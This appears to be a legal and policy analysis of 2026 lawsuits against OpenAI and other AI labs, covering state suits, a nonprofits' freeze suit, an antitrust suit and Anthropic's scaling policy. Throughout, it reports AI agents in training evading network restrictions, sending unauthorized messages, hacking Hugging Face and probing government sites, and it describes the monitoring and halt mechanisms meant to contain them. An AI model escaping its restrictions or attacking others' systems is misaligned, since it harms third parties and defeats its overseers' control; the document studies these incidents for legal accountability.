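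OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had already seen agents exchanging unauthorized messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of those observations. Staff closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had found new gaps.

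Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. California says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In both accounts, agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI realized it. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on July 16.

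OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its account is a specific disclosure, which makes it far more useful to a plaintiff than the 2023 extinction statement.

State officials responded quickly to the Hugging Face breach. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states wanted answers from the company. Alabama, one of the 15, then opened its own investigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In late September, an advocacy group sued over the attack, arguing that OpenAI is "responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its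 AI agents hacking again*).

### The first pause

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when it published the paper on August 18.

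Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI cited as a reason early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. It said its new security measures had caused great expense and delay, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Accepting such expense and delay makes a signal informative, although the company was preparing to sell shares and so also had a commercial reason to avoid a second attack.

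### Florida's motion and the second pause

On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wanted the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors off ChatGPT, and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety.

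Florida relied on the defendants' own warnings. According to the motion, they had publicly endorsed an injunction and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, said that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. Uthmeier also claimed that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

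OpenAI paused training for a second time that month, and the sequence of events is important because it would be easy to credit Florida:

- **September 20:** An agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that staff ended the run about two and a half hours later.
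- **September 25:** OpenAI published a technical report on the escape. It also disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites.
- **September 26:** The wider pause was public, as Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that day.
- **September 28:** Florida filed its motion.
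- **October 1:** The pause ended.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says the whole pause began on September 20. In its September report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently decided" to pause other work on its most capable models. The pause began before the motion on either account, so the motion cannot have caused it. Florida's June lawsuit and the other states' investigations were already under way and may have added to the pressure, but the escape is enough to explain the decision.

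OpenAI ended the pause without a court order, three days after Florida filed. It had told Condon that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". By November it was running its most advanced training without live internet access and said that a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds. These were substantial changes, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to keep them.

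On the day of Florida's motion, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. The two sides were therefore close on the principle, but Florida wanted an independent check that a court could enforce, while OpenAI was writing guidelines for itself.

Altman's calls for a slowdown do not give Florida an easy win. A court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff

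- is likely to win the case,
- faces irreparable harm without the order,
- has no adequate remedy in damages, and
- can show that the order would serve the public interest.

His warnings help show irreparable harm and that an order would serve the public interest, but they are little evidence of whether OpenAI deceived Floridians. A person can also want the government to slow a whole industry without agreeing to an order that stops one company while its competitors continue. And the remedy fits the June complaint badly, because most of that complaint concerns how OpenAI sold ChatGPT, not how it trains new models. No ruling had been reported by early December.

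A plaintiff in Hawaii asked for a halt before Florida did. He explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted a pause in Hawaii until the company adopted better safety measures. He also relied on nuisance law and on statements by former safety researchers. A state attorney general is a stronger plaintiff because the law authorizes him to act for the public without an injury of his own.

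### Eight more states

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people toward suicide and violence. They also say that the harm to teenagers and the attacks by agents were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately.

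Idaho's consumer protection complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms that the public has already suffered, according to Fortune. Idaho can use OpenAI's warnings to argue that the threat is plausible. It will have more trouble treating the threat as an injury, because Idahoans have not yet lost anything to a collapse. The allegation is more useful as a reason for an injunction than as a basis for penalties.

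OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, so much of the conduct alleged in the complaints may predate that version. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

OpenAI also said that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack. In November, California alleged that the company had told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control during testing. Both statements could be true if most of the incidents were minor, but the count doesn't show how serious they were.

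### California's complaint

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, rather than its newer AI safety statute. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its commercial company. Unlike Florida's complaint, California's does not name Altman.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that OpenAI's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, help show that the July attack was foreseeable. He also argues that the company's assurances about safeguards were deceptive. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but the state alleges that it ignored its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that the safeguards were too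 weak.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting what it was doing about the danger of cyberattacks, much as smokers sued tobacco companies for misrepresenting "light" cigarettes. He therefore does not need to prove that OpenAI hid the danger.

The old warnings are probably the weakest part of the case on foreseeability. Researchers at OpenAI helped write a well-known 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, for example, but it was mostly about people who might use AI to attack others. Foreseeing a criminal with an AI tool is different from foreseeing that a test will escape. The complaint has more specific allegations:

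- OpenAI knew that the models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive and deceptive actions.
- It deliberately left out or removed protections while it experimented with them.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

OpenAI's August account supports much of this. In it, OpenAI acknowledges the reduced safeguards and the signs in May, though it says the responsible leaders did not appreciate them. OpenAI also conceded in its August 18 post that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Bonta could compare that concession with whatever OpenAI told the public about monitoring before July.

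Under section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use a defendant's later precautions to prove negligence, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. OpenAI can therefore argue that its pauses and stronger isolation can't be used to prove earlier negligence. But the rule doesn't necessarily cover a statement about what went wrong. A company that quietly improves its security is therefore safer in court than one that also publishes a detailed explanation, an example of the discouragement Ramakrishnan fears.

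In his complaint, Bonta says the attack was the predictable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He rejects talk of "rogue" AI, which he says evokes science fiction. OpenAI described the attack as a warning shot for the world, which makes it sound like a new problem that confronts everyone. A court that sees it that way may hesitate to blame one company, so the state would rather present it as ordinary carelessness with dangerous equipment.

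The state still cites catastrophic risk to argue for urgency. Its complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The state may struggle to use that quotation as proof against the company under California's narrow rule on employees' statements, but the quotation helps explain why Bonta wants an order now, before a worse incident.

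### Nuisance and penalties

A public nuisance claim fits the attack better than a failure-to-warn claim, because Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's tests. The complaint similarly argues that governments, businesses and other internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

The defendant's knowledge also matters in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint, because they had promoted it for use inside homes while actually knowing it was hazardous. The companies eventually paid $305 million to settle. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, because the state accuses it of running the dangerous tests itself, while the paint companies' products caused harm in other people's houses.

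California wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance and the surrender of improper gains. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to The Next Web's *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. The second and third rows of the table below use invented numbers.

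| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each misleading public statement | 1,000 | $2.5 million |
| Each Californian who received a misleading assurance | 10 million | $25 billion |

Courts have based penalties on large numbers of violations before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI would argue that hardly anyone chose ChatGPT because of what the company wrote about its testing environments. An attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a statement, but a judge can consider how much the statement mattered when setting the penalty.

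OpenAI's main public reply is that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces. That may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but it is a limited legal defense because American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand found tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although most tugs had none. The reply may even help the state show that the problem was foreseeable, since OpenAI should have expected a problem that every lab has.

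The state also wants information OpenAI has not volunteered. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case survives an early motion to dismiss, his lawyers can demand internal test results and staff warnings under a judge's supervision. Similar documents decided much of the asbestos and tobacco litigation. No ruling in California's case had been reported by early December.

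## Lawsuits built on executives' own warnings

Two groups of private plaintiffs have based entire lawsuits on AI leaders' statements about the danger, with opposite aims. Four nonprofits argue that companies that admit they might cause a catastrophe must stop building more powerful models. A group of chatbot subscribers argues that many of the same leaders broke the law by publicly agreeing that everyone should slow down.

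### The nonprofits' complaint

On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI brought a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for the plaintiffs.

The plaintiffs in the tobacco cases had to prove that the companies lied. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits instead call the AI companies frank about the danger and say that they are right. Besides Altman's 2015 remarks and Amodei's 25%, they quote:

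- Altman's remark, published in 2016, that he preps for survival partly in case AI attacks people
- Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and his warning in 2023 of "civilization destruction"
- Amodei's warning about a large-scale biological attack
- the passage in Anthropic's prospectus that doubts whether insurers could cover a catastrophe
- Zuckerberg's wish to make sure humanity keeps control of superintelligence

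The plaintiffs combine these remarks with what AI agents have already done. Their first paragraph covers the attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to hack a University of New Mexico digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. All of these incidents involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX can therefore argue that the plaintiffs have little against them beyond their leaders' remarks, and Zuckerberg's are mild.

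### Five practices

The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff "borrow" another law, because a business practice that breaks that law is also unlawful competition. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. The table shows the obstacles the companies seem most likely to raise.

| Practice | Strongest evidence | Main obstacle |
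|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI | Anthropic tells investors that Claude does more and more of its research | No statute forbids it |
| Developing AGI or superintelligence | The companies' stated goals | No statute forbids it, and people define both terms differently |
| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | Executives' warnings | The catastrophe has not happened |
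| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI was testing those models, and had not deployed them |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Repeated escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic | The same, for escapes during tests |

The practices that executives warn about most are the hardest to match to an existing law. Hacking fits existing law best, but the usual criminal statutes require knowledge or intent. A plaintiff would have to show that the developer had that knowledge or intent, since nobody can prosecute an AI agent.

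The nonprofits fill most of this gap with public nuisance claims. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. In California, a private plaintiff can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury. Borrowing nuisance law through the Unfair Competition Law may avoid that requirement, though the companies will argue that this evades a rule the legislature meant to keep.

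According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on November 12. The order would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable ones.

### Do the nonprofits have standing?

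Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters then limited private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, so a general fear of extinction isn't enough to sue.

The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the companies' models. The state's highest court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court counted such time only if the group spent it on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit.

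The companies would reply that the nonprofits chose to work on AI and that no particular model forced them to. That reply is strongest against the Alliance for Secure AI, which can hardly say that AI risk distracted it from its work, since its work is AI risk. Irreplaceable has a better argument for standing because it says it moved resources from other projects. It would still need to link its spending to each defendant, but standing looks like the most manageable of the plaintiffs' problems.

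A federal court would be less receptive to such a suit. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2010 that their speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. The AI nonprofits can quote warnings from the executives in charge, whereas the physicists running the collider had denied that it was dangerous.

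### Is a future risk enough?

Judges can stop a nuisance before it hurts anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a toxic waste dump and made its owner dig up the waste, although state regulators had issued permits for the site. The court found it highly probable that the dump would cause substantial injury.

Extinction estimates of 10% or 25% do not make a catastrophe highly probable. But one of the Illinois judges, Howard Ryan, wrote separately that the required probability should fall as the possible harm becomes more severe. Suppose a dump has a 60% chance of killing 100 people, and an AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million. The expected deaths are 60 from the dump and 1,000 from the model. Under the majority's test, a court would stop only the dump, while Ryan's approach could justify stopping both.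 The nonprofits need a California court to reason as Ryan did, but his opinion does not bind courts there.

They have an easier argument about hacking, because a court can forbid conduct that has already happened and is likely to happen again. OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions in May, July and September.

### From "could" to "will"

Nearly all the remarks the nonprofits quote are about what AI could do over many years, not what any company's next model will do, and several come with a condition, such as inadequate safeguards. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) also criticizes the plaintiffs for treating incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. He points out that people use aircraft and medicines that they can't predict perfectly. The nonprofits could fairly answer that regulators have to approve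 a new airliner or drug before anyone sells it.

A judge would also have to ask how much the order would reduce the danger. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and freezing five companies would lower it only to 9% because developers in China and elsewhere would carry on. In a world of eight billion people, that reduction would prevent 80 million expected deaths, which could easily justify the freeze. But in 99 cases out of 100 the freeze would make no difference to whether humanity survived, and a judge used to asking whether an order will probably prevent an injury might refuse to grant it. The companies will also argue that a freeze would increase the danger by giving the lead to less careful developers.

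The executives' estimates don't answer either point. Amodei did not say how far his 25% would fall if Anthropic stopped.

### Can a judge freeze a technology?

California courts sometimes decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when doing so would make them act as regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court refused to police staffing levels in nursing homes because a state agency was better equipped to do it. AI companies can make the same argument and add that politicians are now dealing with the problem. ABC News notes that Democrats had just won back control of Congress and were stressing the need to regulate AI.

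The plaintiffs' best answer is that no agency licenses frontier models, so the court has no regulator to defer to. Judges have also set numerical limits before. In 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order for California to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of what the prisons were designed to hold. But prisoners there were already dying from poor medical care, and Congress had passed a law that specified when judges could limit a prison's population.

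The wording of the AI order is also a problem. A company can be punished for disobeying an injunction, so it must be able to tell what the injunction forbids. A new model might be better than its predecessor at chemistry, worse at hacking and much cheaper to run. Somebody would have to decide whether it was "more capable", and judges would probably need a technical expert to supervise every release.

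California law would normally require the nonprofits to post a bond if they asked for a freeze before trial. The bond would cover the companies' losses, which could reach billions of dollars, if the order turned out to be wrong. State attorneys general don't have to post a bond, which is one reason a suit like California's is a more practical way to get an early order.

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September that lawyers doubted anyone could sue before a disaster. They are probably right about suits seeking a complete freeze. A narrower order, such as one forbidding hacking tests on any network with a route to the internet, is easier to imagine. The eight states suing OpenAI are asking for something in between. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want to bar the company from developing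 self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI would find even that condition hard to meet, because nobody yet knows how to ensure such alignment.

The nonprofits' suit addresses one of OpenAI's complaints by naming five companies. After Florida's September filing, an OpenAI spokesperson had said that policies should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and no defendant had filed a response by November 13.

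### Extinction evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Another court has already had to decide how to handle testimony about extinction. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk claimed that Altman had deceived him about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, gave pre-trial testimony on December 2, 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the exchange in which a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction.

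Russell answered that it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He could not say where the widely quoted figures came from. He thought humanity would accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million per year, and that nothing AI executives had said suggested the real risk was anywhere near that low. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade works out at just over 1% a year, about a million times Russell's limit. Russell also testified that Hassabis had told him the companies were in a race they could not pull out of.

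Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also handled the states' case against Meta, limited Russell's testimony at trial after OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the jury did not hear his wider concerns about extinction. The limit was reasonable because the jury had to consider what OpenAI's founders had promised one another, and the probability of human extinction has very little bearing on that.

The nonprofits should do better on relevance because their case is about the danger itself, but reliability would be harder to show. Since *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges have had to exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation, and the companies could quote Russell's own answer to argue that every extinction estimate is speculative. Courts generally don't hold a party's own statements to that standard. A judge might therefore consider Amodei's 25%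 estimate but exclude an independent scientist's, even though Amodei has no better method.

Russell's testimony also suggests another argument, that the companies can't show the risk is acceptably small if nobody can measure it. A regulator could refuse a license on that ground, but in a lawsuit the plaintiffs normally have to prove their claim, so the uncertainty helps the companies.

### The subscribers' antitrust suit

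On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

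*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains the plaintiffs' theory that competition would have produced better models sooner, so an agreement to slow down makes a subscription worth less. The plaintiffs object to rivals slowing down together, but not to one company deciding to do so by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself says AI "could kill us all" if private deals between the companies control its safety.

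Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not *parallel conduct*, where rivals make the same choice independently. If one gas station raises its price and the station across the street follows, neither has broken the law unless they agreed to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to set out facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because parallel conduct alone could just as easily result from independent decisions.

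The subscribers' best precedent is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain sent eight film distributors letters that each named all eight and asked for limits on cheap tickets. The distributors complied. The Court held that accepting an invitation to act together could amount to an agreement even if the distributors had never spoken to one another. The subscribers can present Amodei's essay as the invitation and the three replies as acceptances. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing publicly.

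They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement helps their case because when a company does something that would hurt it if it acted alone, that is evidence it expected its rivals to do the same.

But the distributors in 1939 changed their contracts. It is much less clear what the AI leaders agreed to do, by when or by how much. Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs or at least enabled them, which suggests that the talks had not yet happened. OpenAI's pause later in September followed an escape by one of its own agents, so the pause is weak evidence of a joint plan.

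If there was an agreement, safety concerns may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding because they said cheap work could lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An agreement on how to test models would be much easier to defend than one on how fast to improve them, since companies can share a testing standard and still compete.

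### Asking the government to act

Under the *Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, named after two Supreme Court cases, companies are largely free to lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. In *Noerr* (1961), the Court held that the Sherman Act did not cover railroads' deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would burden truckers. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to lobbying executive officials. The doctrine does not protect shams, in which the petitioner wants to use the process itself to hurt a competitor and doesn't care about the result.

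The doctrine protects the request but not a private deal that accompanies it. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers wanted government action, but they had used a boycott to get it.

| What AI leaders might do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development | Protected |
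| Jointly ask for permission to hold safety talks | Protected |
| Each say publicly that a slowdown would be good | Lawful, but possible evidence of an agreement |
| Promise one another to delay their models | Not protected |
| Delay their models together until Congress acts | Not protected |

The subscribers have drafted their case around this line. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The July statement called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, which is mostly the kind of request the doctrine protects. The exchange on September 12 is harder to classify because Amodei was addressing his competitors and the government at once.

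When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this problem in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The two lawsuits leave the companies ways to slow down without agreeing with one another to do so. Each could act alone, or follow a judge's order if the nonprofits won. A settlement would be riskier, because if all five companies promised the nonprofits to slow down, subscribers could argue that the settlement was itself an agreement between rivals.

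### Would a slowdown be good business?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, has claimed that exposure to liability makes a slowdown good business for the labs. This could be true of a joint slowdown but not a solitary one. Suppose delaying a model by three months would save a developer $1 billion in expected damages. If it delays alone, it loses $3 billion as customers switch to its rivals. If all the developers delay, customers have nowhere else to go and it loses only $500 million. The developer would refuse to delay alone but would gain $500 million from a joint delay.

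The subscribers could use this reasoning to show that the companies had a motive to agree, but it does not show that the warnings are insincere. The developer saves the $1 billion only if the delay prevents accidents it would have had to pay for, and liability is meant to make companies care about such accidents.

Supporting a slowdown could also be expensive, because successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for six months, their losses would total $600 million and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. The losses would be difficult to prove, since nobody knows how good the models would have been without the slowdown.

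Meta is not a defendant in this case. Zuckerberg complained about other developers' talk of doom and was not among the leaders who endorsed Amodei's proposals. Staying quiet protected Meta from this suit but not from the one the nonprofits filed.

### Do lawsuits make companies say less?

The nonprofits use the warnings as evidence of the building of dangerous models, while the subscribers treat the public statements as a large part of the offense they allege. A company could avoid the nonprofits' claim by changing what it builds, but the simplest way to avoid the subscribers' claim is to say nothing about what its rivals should do.

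The clearest evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports comes from aviation. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report mistakes in confidence and, in most cases, without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the following year because controllers were now reporting events, many of them minor, that they had previously kept to themselves.

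Evidence from medicine is more mixed. "Apology laws" in many American states stop patients from using a doctor's apology in court. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) found that these laws led to faster settlements and, for the most serious injuries, smaller payments. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used an insurer's data on one medical specialty and found no such benefit. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws were followed by more lawsuits and larger payments, perhaps because apologies alerted patients to mistakes they would have missed.

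Candor can still reduce lawsuits if it comes with compensation. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering them money. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not explain the whole decline.

Companies' reports on their own violations are probably the nearest comparison to AI developers' incident reports. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own breaches of environmental law. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their violations if the law gave them immunity, which supports the worry that the threat of lawsuits discourages disclosure. But facilities were also more likely to report if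 regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. A company that expects an inspector to find a problem has less to gain from hiding it. Similarly, Nelson and Pritchard found that companies at greater risk of shareholder suits disclosed more risks.

There is little sign so far that AI leaders have stopped giving general warnings. Wang posted his warning about AI self-improvement ten days after the nonprofits sued Meta, his employer. But this is one executive's post, written soon after the suit, and a lawyer may not have reviewed it.

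A chilling effect would also be hard to see, because outsiders don't know when a company decides not to write an incident report. The public would lose little if executives gave fewer percentage estimates of risk. The most damage would come from losing detailed accounts like the one OpenAI published on the Hugging Face attack, which are also what a cautious lawyer would cut first.

Lawmakers can keep a report from being used in court while still allowing lawsuits over the conduct it describes. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its view of the cause, which federal law bars from use in suits for damages. Victims can still sue the airline using the underlying facts and their own experts. A similar rule for AI incidents would let Hugging Face sue over an attack on its computers while making it safer for the developer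 to explain how its agents got out.

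## Safety frameworks and the laws that make them enforceable

A lawyer can advise an AI developer to say less about danger, but the leading developers have already published safety frameworks in which they promise what they will do about it. The companies write these promises themselves and have loosened some of them as their models became more dangerous. California, New York and the European Union now attach legal duties to such documents.

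### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was built on if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. In the most important commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic accepted that the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

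Anthropic loosened some details before it gave up that promise. In October 2024 it allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three, because frequent testing had crowded out better testing. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, the same month it first applied the safeguards at that level. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that stage.

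On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a general promise with narrower ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out when the company will delay a model. In that version, "highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
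| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Anything else | "Strongly consider" pausing |

The general duty to delay therefore disappears when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous situation. It may also be the usual one, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

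Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if one developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Its tests had also given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. And according to RAND, the strictest security Anthropic might need was "currently not possible" without government help.

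Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. An Anthropic employee replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. One reader commented on the essay that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

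The employee is right about the text, and Anthropic says it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and falling behind careless rivals. But the company had received credit for a promise that sounded firmer than it was, and it withdrew the promise before keeping it would have put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's board can change the policy again after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

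### Crossing the threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the overall rate of progress. Suppose developers normally get a threefold gain each year from more computing power and another threefold gain from better methods, for a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but other obstacles slowed it by as much.

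On November 9, Anthropic published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold by itself. The next day, in an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen in current ones.

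Anthropic recommends that any developer that crosses this threshold show that neither a hostile state nor the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. But once it crosses the threshold, it must get an outside review if it removes important information from the public version of its risk report.

Anthropic then went further than its policy seems to require. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei revealed on November 30 that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve future ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models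 to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

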